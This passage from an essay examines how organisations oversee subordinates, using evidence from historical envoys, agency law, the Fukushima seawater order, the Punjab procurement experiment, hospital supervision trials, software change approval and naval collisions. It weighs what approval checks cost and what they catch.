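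The rival Dutch company tried to keep tighter control by running its Asian trade through one headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there protected their existing business and failed to pursue direct trade with China. Loose control gave the English company markets and information that its directors would not have known to ask for. The directors had not planned this, and in their letters they repeatedly demanded that captains hurry home.

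The captains' freedom could be terrible for other people. In 1753 a captain named Henry Kent took 74 enslaved people aboard at Madagascar, and 71 more from another ship, although the company was not officially engaged in the slave trade at the time. He also missed the season for sailing home, which cost the company money. The company could have fined him for the delay, but no penalty would have undone the harm he did to the people he took aboard.

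### Agency of necessity

English law has its own test for whether someone was entitled to exceed his powers because he could not reach the owner. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, traces it to ship's masters who ran out of money in foreign ports. They could not get instructions from the owners, so the courts let them pledge the ship or sell some of the cargo to continue the voyage.

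Such a deal binds the owner, even though she never approved it, if nobody could get her instructions in time, the action was necessary, and the person acting for her did so reasonably and in good faith. A more limited rule covers people who only want their expenses back, as the railway did after it paid to stable the horse.

The test is weak because a court applies it after everyone has acted. Vollans points out that a merchant who buys cargo from a ship's master needs to know whether the master tried to contact the owner. The merchant has no way to check, and the law does not let him rely on the master's word. An honest master may therefore struggle to find a buyer in the emergencies the rule is meant for.

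As communication gets faster, fewer cases qualify. A ship's master may sell fruit that will rot in three weeks if a reply takes two months, but if a reply takes an hour, he has to ask first, as the railway with the tomatoes should have done, unless the fruit will spoil within the hour. Vollans nevertheless argues that phones and email are not the main obstacle today, because courts interpret "necessary" so strictly that few actions would qualify anyway. For salvage, the law now gives a ship's master standing authority to sign a rescue contract on behalf of the owners of the ship and its cargo, so he no longer has to prove that he couldn't reach them.

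### Ratification and disavowal

When no emergency rule applies, the executive can either ratify what her subordinate did, which makes it count as authorised, or disavow it. Studniberg's *Revisiting the Self-Authorizing Agent* (2012–13) explains that courts have traditionally refused to let a subordinate give himself authority simply by claiming to have it.

A Canadian fraud case from 1979 shows how an executive can lose this protection. A sales clerk named Cook ordered platinum in his employer's name, invented a customer for it, and sold it back to the supplier in the customer's name for more than $800,000. In 1966 the supplier asked the employer about the odd payments. The employer referred the question to Cook, who said nothing was wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada made the supplier bear the losses from before the referral and the employer bear those from after it, because the referral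 had made Cook appear to have authority. The employer had also wasted its best chance to catch Cook by letting him answer questions about his own conduct.

Governments have faced the same choice when their envoys exceeded instructions. In April 1809 David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, agreed that Britain would lift its restrictions on American shipping, and President James Madison reopened trade with Britain. Erskine had signed without securing the conditions in his instructions, one of which would have let the Royal Navy seize American ships that traded with France. The foreign secretary, George Canning, disavowed the agreement in May and recalled Erskine. By the time the news reached Madison in July, hundreds of American ships had sailed. Britain let ships that had relied on the agreement finish their voyages. Madison restored the trade ban in August, and the two governments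 trusted each other less than before.

Nicholas Trist was negotiating an end to the war between the United States and Mexico when President James Polk recalled him in October 1847. The letter reached him in November. Trist believed that Mexico's government was ready to make peace and might fall if he left, so he stayed and wrote a long letter explaining why. In February 1848 he signed a treaty that gave the United States a vast territory, including California, for $15 million, which was less than he had been allowed to offer. Polk was furious, but the terms were largely those he had originally asked for, so he sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it with some changes. He also dismissed Trist and stopped his pay from the date of the recall. Congress did not pay him until 1871. An executive can thus accept an act and still punish the person responsible, but few subordinates will want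 to act on those terms.

In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, Britain's high commissioner in southern Africa, wanted to break the power of the Zulu kingdom, but London had told him that it did not want a war. Part of the route between them had no telegraph cable, so messages took weeks. That November the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, complained to the prime minister, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph", and added that he might not manage it with one. In December Frere sent the Zulu king demands that the king could hardly accept, and in January 1879 British troops invaded. Within two weeks a Zulu army had killed about 1,300 men on the British side at Isandlwana. The government censured Frere, but he had committed it to a war it had not wanted. It sent reinforcements and by the summer had destroyed the kingdom.

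Erskine and Trist had signed agreements that could have little effect without their governments' cooperation, so their superiors still had a real decision to make. Frere had started a war, which continued regardless of what the British government thought of him.

Control after the fact therefore depends on three conditions. The executive must be able to see what her subordinate did, which the Hudson's Bay Company apparently failed to do with Spurrell. She must be able to correct it, which the government in London could not do with Frere. She must also have some hold over the subordinate afterwards, which the East India Company lacked with many of its captains and which may not exist with an AI agent.

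### What the telegraph changed

The telegraph let envoys ask before they acted, which might seem to remove the need for such arrangements. In *Under the Wire* (2003), a history of diplomacy and the telegraph, David Nickles found that the telegraph gave foreign ministries more control and reduced their envoys' independence, though envoys kept some influence over events. Before the telegraph, governments could make terrible mistakes for lack of news. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that were one of the main American complaints.

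But Nickles also shows that slow communication was sometimes useful. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped a British mail ship and seized two Confederate envoys. Many people in Britain wanted war. No transatlantic cable was working, so each side waited weeks for the other's reply, which gave people time to calm down. Telegrams put pressure on ministers to answer quickly. They were also expensive, which encouraged people to write short messages that were easy to misunderstand.

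Ministers also had more to read and decide, like the executives in Bloom and colleagues' model, whose subordinates pass more problems up when asking becomes easier. An envoy who could ask about everything had less reason to form his own judgement or take responsibility for it.

### The seawater order at Fukushima

A subordinate may disobey or lie even when a superior can reach him instantly. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next evening the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, began pumping seawater into one of the reactors. An executive of TEPCO, the plant's owner, phoned from the prime minister's office and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Officials there were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction.

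Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to hear. Then, on a video link with headquarters, Yoshida loudly ordered a halt. The pumps kept running. TEPCO later told the public that pumping had stopped for about 55 minutes, and Yoshida didn't reveal the truth until late May. He kept his job until he fell ill later that year.

There is a good case for what he did. He knew more about the reactor than the people in Tokyo. A pause could have caused irreparable damage, whereas he could have turned off the pumps at any time if continuing had proved dangerous. If he had refused openly, his superiors might have forced him to stop.

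However, Yoshida also left his superiors with false information in the middle of an emergency. If headquarters had planned its next step on the assumption that the reactor was getting no water, it could have made a serious mistake without knowing why. A Spanish viceroy who suspended an order at least had to tell the Council. The outcome also doesn't settle whether Yoshida was right, because later analysis suggests that most of the seawater leaked into other pipes and very little reached the reactor core.

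## What waiting for approval costs and what it catches

Yoshida kept the pumps running because he thought a pause would do more harm than a mistake. An executive who makes subordinates wait for approval makes the opposite judgement, that the mistakes a check prevents would do more harm than the delay. Of the four approaches, holding decisions for the executive or a stand-in delays every one of those decisions, while written rules, mission command and answering afterwards let most work go ahead at once. To choose between them, an executive needs to know how long an answer takes and how much harm the check prevents.

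### How a queue of requests grows

A busy reviewer takes much longer to answer a request than to review it. Suppose she needs three minutes per request on average, so she can handle 20 an hour. If requests arrive at random, review times vary at random and she takes requests in order, the standard formula for the mean time from request to answer is

1/(μ − λ) hours,

where μ is her capacity per hour, here 20, and λ is the number of requests per hour.

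| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average number already there when a new one arrives | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 39 | 2 hours |

Each new request waits three minutes for every request ahead of it, then three minutes for its own review. At 18 requests an hour, there are nine ahead of it on average, so the total wait is 30 minutes. The last row has only 8% more requests than the one above it, but the wait is four times as long. A busy quarter of an hour leaves a backlog that the reviewer needs spare time to clear, and at 19.5 requests an hour she has hardly any. She can't get ahead during a quiet quarter of an hour because she has nothing to review yet.

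A task that needs several approvals, one after another, has to wait for each. When the reviewer receives 18 requests an hour, ten approvals take five hours, although the reviewer spends only half an hour on them.

The reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less carefully. If she spends two minutes on each request instead of three, her capacity rises from 20 requests an hour to 30. With 18 requests arriving an hour, the mean time from submission to decision falls from 30 minutes to five. Skimming saves more time when the queue is longer, so an overloaded reviewer has a strong reason to start rubber-stamping.

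The delay grows much more when nobody reviews at night. Suppose requests arrive around the clock at six an hour and the reviewer works eight hours a day. She can handle 160 a day and receives only 144, but she finds 96 waiting every morning. Because six more arrive each hour, she needs almost seven hours to catch up. Even without random variation, the mean time to an answer is about 7.6 hours. With a reviewer on duty day and night, it would be about four minutes.

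Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what the check catches. Let *p* be the share of requests that would do harm, *r* the share of those that the check stops, *H* the average harm, and *D* the average cost of delay, review and mistaken refusals per request. The check is worth having if

*p*·*r*·*H* > *D*.

If one request in 100 would do $1,000 of damage and the reviewer catches half of these, the check is worth $5 per request. An organization can usually estimate from its own records how much damage a harmful request would do. It is much harder to find out how many requests are harmful and what share of those the reviewer catches, because nobody sees the harm that a check prevented.

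### The Punjab procurement experiment

The best evidence on slow approval comes from *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment with about 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. An officer buys what his colleagues ask for. He collects quotes, usually three, then chooses a seller and takes delivery. He sends the paperwork to the district office of the Accountant General, a federal agency that must approve the payment before the seller gets any money. If the agency is not satisfied, it can ask for more documents.

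This check mostly covered paperwork. Officers told the economists that incomplete documents were more likely than overpaying to seriously damage their careers. Meanwhile, prices for the same item varied enormously. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that offices paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

In June 2014 the economists randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups, and 587 of them took part:

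- The autonomy group received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or a tenth of an average office's budget) to spend without prior approval. For their other purchases, officers received an official list of the only documents the Accountant General could require.
- The performance-pay group competed for bonuses. A committee ranked officers by value for money. The top 7.5% received two months' salary, and three-quarters of officers received something.
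- A third group had both.
- A control group had neither.

Auditors still examined the cash purchases after the end of the financial year, so the experiment compared a check before payment with a later check, not with no check at all.

Officers recorded the details of each purchase in an online system, and researchers visited offices at random to verify the entries. The main comparison covered 11,771 purchases of 25 ordinary goods, such as paper, light bulbs and soap, in the financial year 2015–16. Officers with autonomy paid about 9% less than the control group for the same goods, and they did not buy lower-quality goods or different quantities. Performance pay alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could be chance, and adding it to autonomy did not clearly lower them further. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the autonomy group saved enough to run five more schools.

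To find out whether delay was the problem, the economists measured how slow each district's monitor was. They used the share of the district's purchases that the monitor had approved in June of the previous year, before the autonomy group received its new powers. An office in Punjab loses any money it has not spent by the end of June, so a monitor who holds back approvals until then has great power over the officer.

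| Share of purchases approved in June | Effect of autonomy on prices | Effect of performance pay on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22% | None | Lower |
| 22% to 48% | Lower | Lower |
| Above 48% | Lower, by as much as 15% to 20% | None |

Autonomy helped officers whose monitors were slow, and performance pay helped those whose monitors were reasonably quick. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 9% average, because the economists had not planned the comparison and nobody assigned monitors to districts at random. Districts with slow monitors may therefore differ in other ways, though the June share was unrelated to a district's population, poverty, health or education.

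Sellers probably charge more when they expect to wait for their money, but this explains only part of the saving. Even if the cash had spared officers a six-month delay, sellers would have had to charge 242% annual interest to account for the whole fall in prices. The officers' behaviour seems to have mattered more. Under slow monitors, officers with autonomy spent 20% more time on procurement, and a rough calculation links this extra effort to 62% of the saving. They also cared less about whether a seller could offer credit or help them get approval, which had partly guided their choice of sellers under the old system.

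### When the monitor is the worse problem

Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a model in which both the officer and the monitor may be good or bad. A good one acts in the public's interest, while a bad one is corrupt or lazy. To illustrate the model, they set the lowest possible price at 100 and chose these values for the other cases:

| | No prior approval | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
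|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor restrains a bad officer and saves 10. A bad monitor adds 35 to the price a good officer would pay, because he demands a bribe or delays payment until sellers charge more. He adds 15 to the price a bad officer would pay, because he and the officer both want something from the purchase.

Suppose half the officers are bad. Without prior approval, the average price is 111.5. Requiring approval raises it to 121.5 if half the monitors are bad too, but lowers it to 109.5 if only one monitor in ten is bad. In this example, approval lowers the price only when fewer than one monitor in six is bad, so the monitors have to be much better than the officers they check.

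In the model, performance pay turns bad officers into good ones. This saves 13 under a good monitor but only 3 under a bad one, because the bad monitor takes most of the benefit for himself. That would explain why bonuses worked only where approvals were fairly quick.

The economists conclude that the average monitor in Punjab was a worse problem than the average officer. This fits their results, but they had no good direct measure of either's honesty. They gave officers a dice game designed to detect dishonesty, and the scores did not predict the prices the officers paid. A slow monitor may be honest but have too much to read. In the economists' model, he is a bad monitor because he raises prices as a corrupt one does. But hiring a second reviewer would help an honest monitor with a long queue, while in a corrupt office it might add one more person to bribe. The economists did not test faster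 approval on its own, so their results do not show that removing the check was better than speeding it up.

The study also covered only one year of autonomy, with officers who were already in their jobs. VoxDev notes that greater freedom might eventually attract dishonest people to the officers' job, although monitors might improve once their own job offered fewer chances to profit from delay.

### Closer supervision in hospitals

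The check in the Punjab experiment was slow. Two hospital trials tested a closer check that caused little delay, so it is easier to see what that check caught.

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) studied a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania for a year. Residents (junior doctors) staffed the unit every night. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensive care specialist was also there from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents could phone a specialist at home, who received a median of two calls a night.

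Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence did not detectably shorten stays or reduce deaths. In the weeks with a specialist, 19% of patients died in the unit, compared with 18% in the other weeks. The specialist's presence also did not clearly help patients admitted at night, the sickest patients, or those who arrived when the residents were least experienced.

Kerlin and colleagues suggest that a resident who can telephone a specialist may do as well as one with a specialist present. They also cite a 2012 study of 49 American intensive care units, in which night specialists were associated with fewer deaths only where specialists did not routinely care for patients during the day. An extra check seems to add most where the existing ones are weak. Similarly, ventilator protocols made little difference in a well-staffed unit. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units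 in England* also found no link between night cover and deaths, though it only compared units with their existing staffing and did not test a change.

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, compared two levels of daytime supervision on an ordinary medical ward. Over nine months, 22 senior physicians provided both levels in random order. Under closer supervision, the senior physician joined the residents' morning round of patients already on the ward. Under standard supervision, the senior physician saw new patients with the residents but discussed the others with them later in the day.

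| | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes first-year residents spoke on a round | 64 | 55 |
| First-year residents who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior physicians who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

Errors fell by 15% under closer supervision. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would be valuable if it were real, so the trial does not show that closer supervision is useless. The last row shows that senior physicians thought care was better when they were present, although the error counts did not clearly support this. Asking the people who perform a check may therefore be an unreliable way to judge it. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor at the University of Utah, noted that the trial took place in a single centre whose training programme emphasised residents' autonomy.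 Residents elsewhere might need more help.

In both trials, the junior doctors could reach a senior one, so neither trial measured what happens when nobody checks. An observational study of emergency departments in Taiwan, *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, gives some idea of how long a check can wait. Patients whose resident worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes did no worse than those whose senior doctor stepped in sooner. When residents worked alone for more than two hours, patients were more likely to return within three days. Harder cases may take longer, which could explain some of the increase in return visits.

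### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies change their products constantly, and some require a senior manager or a board outside the team to approve each significant change. DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud, asked almost 1,000 people in the industry about such rules. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* reported that respondents whose organizations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers".

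This figure is weaker evidence against approval than it seems, because of how DORA sorted respondents into performance groups. It used four measures: how often they released changes, how quickly a change reached users, how fast they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. The first two measure speed, so a slow approval would push a team towards the bottom group even if it did no other harm. DORA also found no evidence that teams with formal outside approval had a smaller share of failed changes. That finding is more useful for judging the check, since approval is supposed to reduce failures.

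Slow approval may even increase the damage from failures. When each release needs a board's approval, teams save up changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault. A release of five changes has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a release of 50 has a 64% chance. The total number of faults is the same either way, but after the larger release the team has to search 50 changes to find the cause of a failure. In the survey, more approvals went with larger, less frequent releases and more failures, which supports this explanation.

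These findings are correlations from a single survey, and DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and friends, so they may not represent the industry. Failures could also have led to the approvals. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so teams with many failures would have more approvals even if the approvals helped.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having a teammate review each change, using automated tests to look for faults, and having people examine risky changes more closely. A second person still has to agree, but a teammate knows the work and can answer sooner.

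AI is now adding to the reviewers' queue. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% of respondents said they relied on AI, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses the company's own data to measure AI's effects. The median time a change spent in review rose by 91% in its 2025 findings and by 441% in its 2026 findings. Faros AI sells tools to software teams, so it has an interest in the subject, but the queue formula predicts a jump like this when reviewers are already busy. Incidents per change also rose by 243% in the 2026 findings, so a team that dropped review because it was slow would be taking a considerable risk.

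### Rare disasters and deterrence

All this evidence concerns fairly common events, such as a high price for paper or a faulty software release. Some checks exist mainly to prevent events so rare that a study of ordinary size would probably miss them.

Suppose one request in 10,000 would cause a loss of $1 million, and a check stops half of these. The check is then worth $50 per request, so it is worth keeping if delay and review cost $20 per request. But if an experiment let 3,000 requests through unchecked, there would be a 74% chance that none of them caused such a loss. In that case, the experimenters would see only the savings from dropping the check.

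Bandiera and colleagues tested for a version of this problem. If autonomy had led to scandals, the highest prices should have risen even as the average fell, but they fell too. However, the test could have missed a few outrageous purchases because it stopped at the 95th percentile, and the economists had already removed the top 1% of prices, most of which seem to have been typing errors. They calculated that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees, or about $100,000, to justify the strict rules. One large fraud could exceed that, though an officer buying stationery with $1,000 in cash has few opportunities to commit one.

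Hospital trials have the same difficulty. If night specialists cut deaths in intensive care from 18% to 17%, they would save one patient in every hundred, which most people would think well worth paying for. A trial would need about 45,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but Kerlin and colleagues had 1,598. They acknowledge that specialists may save a few patients, but too few for a trial of that size to detect.

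Studies can also miss effects they did not set out to measure. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* examined 3,553 patients who died after admission to units with strong daytime cover. In units with night specialists, patients died an average of 2.5 days sooner after admission, and fewer died at night. The study treats both as possible signs of better end-of-life care, a benefit that survival rates would not show. One explanation is that a specialist can discuss ending treatment with a family that evening, while a resident may wait until morning.

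A check may also prevent harm even when no request is refused, since, as Aghion and Tirole warned, people seldom propose what they expect to be rejected. A randomised experiment that removes the check can detect this deterrent effect, but only if people know the check is gone and have time to change their habits. The officers in Punjab knew, but they had autonomy for only a year, and dishonesty might have taken longer to grow. They also still faced a later audit and recorded their prices in a system the researchers could see.

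Short studies also miss some of the drawbacks of checking. The first-year residents in Finn's trial spoke less when a senior physician joined the round. If doctors practice making decisions less during training, they may make worse decisions years later, when nobody is supervising them. The trial lasted nine months, which is too short to show whether this happens.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

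A better experiment would separate the benefit of a check from the harm caused by its delay. An organization could randomly assign similar requests to prompt approval, slow approval, or an audit soon after the act. The prompt group matters most, because the Punjab experiment had nothing like it. If prompt approval did as well as a later audit, the organization could keep requiring approval and hire more reviewers.

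The study would also have to measure what reviewers miss. It could plant harmless requests with known faults among the real ones. It could also have independent experts judge a sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the reviewer's verdict. These checks would give estimates of *p* and *r*, which a count of refusals does not. To measure deterrence, the study would have to announce the arrangements openly and keep them in place for several years.

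Many organizations would have to pool their records, because no one organization has enough disasters to study. The records would need to include near misses, in which a reviewer stopped something that would have done serious damage. The most useful detail in each record would be how long people had to correct the mistake. Making everyone wait for approval achieved little if a later audit would have found most of these mistakes while people could still correct them, but even a slow check might be worth its delay if most of the damage would have been permanent within minutes.

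## Whether subordinates ask when they are told to ask

An executive can avoid a long queue of requests by asking to hear only about unusual or dangerous cases. She then relies on her subordinates to recognise these cases and call her. The British finance ministry's £0 limit on novel spending works this way, and so do the instructions a ship's captain leaves for the night. If a subordinate fails to call, the executive may never find out, because she also gets no calls when nothing has happened.

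### The captain's orders on the USS Fitzgerald

At 1:30 a.m. on June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, the ACX Crystal, off Japan. Seven American sailors died. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin, a 30-second walk away according to ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice*.

Benson had left written orders for the night, which Defense News' *The Drift* (2019) quotes from an internal Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral Brian Fort. The orders required the officer of the deck, who is responsible for the ship's safe navigation during her watch, to tell Benson about any ship that would pass within 6,000 yards (about three nautical miles). She had to tell him when the other ship was 10,000 yards away or 20 minutes before its closest approach, whichever came first. She also had to call him whenever she was in doubt.

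The officer of the deck that night, Lieutenant Sarah Coppock, reported to him once. The timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* shows how often she should have done so:

| Time | Ships passing, or due to pass, within 6,000 yards | Captain told? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 p.m. | 1 | No |
| Midnight | 2 | No |
| 12:15 a.m. | 1 | No |
| 12:34 a.m. | 4 | Yes |
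| 12:58 a.m. | 3 | No |
| 1:08 a.m. | 3, one of them about 650 yards away | No |
| 1:25 a.m. | 3, including the ACX Crystal | No |

That makes 13 unreported ships, the same number Martinez (2018) gives in *USS Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty to role in deadly collision*, his account of Coppock's court-martial.

Coppock had to call Benson whether or not she expected a collision. At 1:17 she plotted a ship that she took to be the Crystal and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards away. She was wrong, but even 1,500 yards was only a quarter of the distance in Benson's orders. Under the 20-minute rule, the call had been due at about 1:10, when the Crystal was 11 nautical miles away. A call at 1:17 would have given Benson 13 minutes before the collision. At 1:22 her assistant recommended slowing down, and Coppock replied that this would complicate the picture. According to the U.S. Navy's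 *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), she had begun preparing a report to the captain but did not finish it in time.

Benson might not have prevented the collision. He had taken command only the month before, and Coppock testified that he had told her to keep the ship at 20 knots. The U.S. Navy review covers three other accidents that year, and in two of them the captain was on the bridge. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had been there for four hours when the ship hit a tanker and ten sailors died. His order to divide the steering and speed controls between two sailors had confused the crew. In the remaining accident, the captain of the USS Lake Champlain was visiting an aircraft carrier when his ship hit a fishing boat. The officer of the deck did not call the person representing him, although standing orders required it.

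### Why the watch officer did not call

Coppock told the court that the crew had an unspoken habit of ignoring the 6,000-yard order, especially in those waters. "We would have called him every five minutes," she said (Cahn, 2018, *Woman Officer at the Wheel in Deadly U.S. Navy Collision Pleads Guilty*). The Navy's timeline supports her estimate, listing 17 ships in 95 minutes, or one every five and a half minutes. But the one report she made covered four ships. If she had grouped the others the same way, seven calls would have been enough, though a call about every 15 minutes would still have left Benson almost no sleep.

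She was pleading guilty and had reason to describe her failure as one the whole crew shared. But other evidence suggests that the captain was normally absent from the bridge at night. Navy Times' *A warship doomed by confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic on the bridge* (2019) reports Fort's finding that from February to May the captain was on the bridge between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on only four of 78 days at sea. Benson's predecessor, Robert Shu, who was in command for most of that period, told Navy Times that he had always reminded the watch to call if they needed anything. The crew had therefore been told to call, both in person and in the written orders.

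Coppock also had less information than she should have. Radar operators in another room, the combat information center, were supposed to track nearby ships and warn the bridge, but she did not consult them because they had given her bad information before. Their radar was set for the open ocean, which made nearby ships harder to see. The bridge's own radar was malfunctioning and tracking more than 200 objects, according to USNI News' *Former Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty to negligence in fatal collision*. The crew's working day had begun at 6 a.m., and some sailors had not slept before their watch started at 10 p.m. It is hard to tell how many of the 13 ships Coppock knew to be inside the limit, because the watch did not work out courses and speeds for most of them.

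The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the bridge team for not acting early to avoid the other ship. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, also lists Benson's poor planning for a dangerous route as a contributing cause. According to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*, the NTSB was concerned that he had not put a more experienced officer on the bridge. It recommended that the Navy improve training in collision rules and teamwork, and broadcast its ships' positions near commercial traffic unless this would compromise operations. The Navy's own review recommended that bridge and radar teams practise together in crowded waters with their captains, and that the fleet limit fatigue and report near misses.

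These measures could help officers notice danger sooner, but they do not deal with an order that applies so often that crews ignore it. The Navy did rewrite its standing orders. Navy Times' *Navy issues new sleep and watch schedule rules for the surface fleet* (2017) describes a plan for simplified orders common to all surface ships. But The Maritime Executive's *Rowden* (2017) pointed out that crews would now have to plot every ship initially expected to pass within 5,000 yards. In crowded waters, that much plotting would leave an officer as busy as Coppock even less time to call.

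### Calls that changed nothing on El Faro

The American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on October 1, 2015, after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people aboard died. The officers did call the captain, Michael Davidson, and investigators later recovered a recording of what people said on the bridge.

Davidson left the bridge at about 8 p.m. Shortly after 11, the third mate phoned to tell him that the hurricane was moving towards their route. The mate called again a few minutes later to say they would be 22 miles from its centre at 4 a.m., and suggested turning south at 2 a.m. Davidson apparently believed that they would be south of the storm by then, and kept the course. The third mate told a colleague that he trusted the captain, but that being so close to such winds didn't sound right. At about 1:20 a.m. the second mate called and also proposed going south, and Davidson told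 her to carry on as planned. He returned to the bridge soon after 4 a.m., and the ship sank less than four hours later.

The mates had newer information than the captain, who relied on a weather service whose storm positions were several hours out of date. In *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the NTSB concluded that he should have gone to the bridge after the calls and that he did not give his officers' suggestions enough consideration. Perhaps the mates should also have told him their fears as plainly as they told each other. A sleepy executive who hears a polite suggestion over the phone can easily approve the existing plan without realising that her subordinate thinks it could be fatal.

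The mates knew enough to turn south on their own, but they needed Davidson's permission because the rule that only he could choose the route applied to safer routes as well as more dangerous ones.

### Shoot-down authority on September 11, 2001

Sometimes subordinates ask and the executive gives a clear answer, but the event is over before the answer reaches anyone who can use it. The first chapter of *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes such a case. Before the attacks, officials understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot down a civilian airliner. Requests for military help with a hijacking were supposed to pass through several levels of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian air traffic agency, before reaching the Pentagon.

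The last of the four hijacked planes, United 93, was flying towards Washington.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:34 a.m. | The FAA's command center tells its headquarters about the hijacking of United 93 |
| 9:49 | The command center asks headquarters whether to request fighters, and gets no decision |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | The military's regional air defence center first hears of the hijacking |
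| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney, told that a plane is 80 miles away, authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney phones President George W. Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the regional air defence center |

At 9:49 the official at headquarters answered, "Oh, God, I don't know," and added that everybody had just left the room. The plane Cheney discussed was almost certainly United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney and Bush remembered an earlier call in which Bush had given the authority, but the commission found no record of it.

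The commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so an order that arrived at 10:31 would have been too late even if the passengers had not acted. Officers at the regional center also did not pass the order to the fighters over Washington and New York, because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Leaders in Washington believed these pilots had permission to shoot, but the pilots had been told only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. A second group of fighters began taking off from a base near Washington at 10:38 with permission to fire, which their general had obtained through the Secret Service. Bush and Cheney did not know about this.

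Asking faster would have helped, but several steps remained after the answer. To find out whether asking can work in an emergency, an organization should measure the time from when someone notices the problem until the person who must act has understood the reply. If this is longer than the emergency will last, the organization needs an advance order or a subordinate with authority to decide.

### How often doctors fail to call

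Accident reports cover cases that ended badly, so they can show how asking breaks down but not how often. Suppose subordinates face 1,000 dangerous situations and call the executive in 950 of them. If her help prevents nine accidents in ten, 95 of those situations still end in an accident. If all 50 situations without a call do too, then nobody called in 34% of the accidents, although subordinates failed to call only 5% of the time. A bad habit could also go unreported for years if it didn't cause an accident. The Fitzgerald had nearly collided with another ship in mid-May 2017, but the U.S. Navy found that the Fitzgerald's leaders made no effort to learn why. In September, The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Pacific Fleet Orders More Near-Miss Reporting* (2017) described strict new rules for recording such events.

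Hospitals give a better idea of how often people fail to ask, because researchers can look at every case that required a call, including those in which the patient came to no harm. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), by ElBardissi, Regenbogen and colleagues, examined 80 serious events among surgical patients that junior doctors should have reported to the senior surgeon. The junior doctors did not report 26 of them. When they did call, the conversation changed the patient's treatment about a third of the time, so many of the missing calls would probably have been useful.

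The reasons doctors give for not asking are mostly social and have little to do with whether they can telephone a senior. In *Resident uncertainty in clinical decision making and impact on patient care* (Farnan, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), junior doctors told interviewers that they feared revealing gaps in their knowledge and losing their independence. *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009), based on observation and interviews in teaching hospitals, similarly found that trainees weighed the importance of the question against how approachable the senior doctor was and how asking would affect their reputation. These doctors are in training and their seniors assess them, so they may worry about asking more than an experienced deputy would.

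The Harvard hospitals then introduced written guidelines on which events required a call, and the share of events that went unreported to a senior surgeon fell from 26 in 80 to 1 in 47 (Arriaga and colleagues, 2011, *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns in inpatient surgical care*). The drop is large, but the numbers are small, the study had no comparison group, and doctors may have called more because they knew somebody was counting.

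A much larger trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), was less encouraging. It randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce an emergency team that any member of staff could call or to continue as before. Staff learned which warning signs were reasons to call, such as a very fast pulse or low blood pressure, and could also call if they were seriously worried. Hospitals with a team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But among patients who showed the warning signs and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. The trial found no clear reduction in deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

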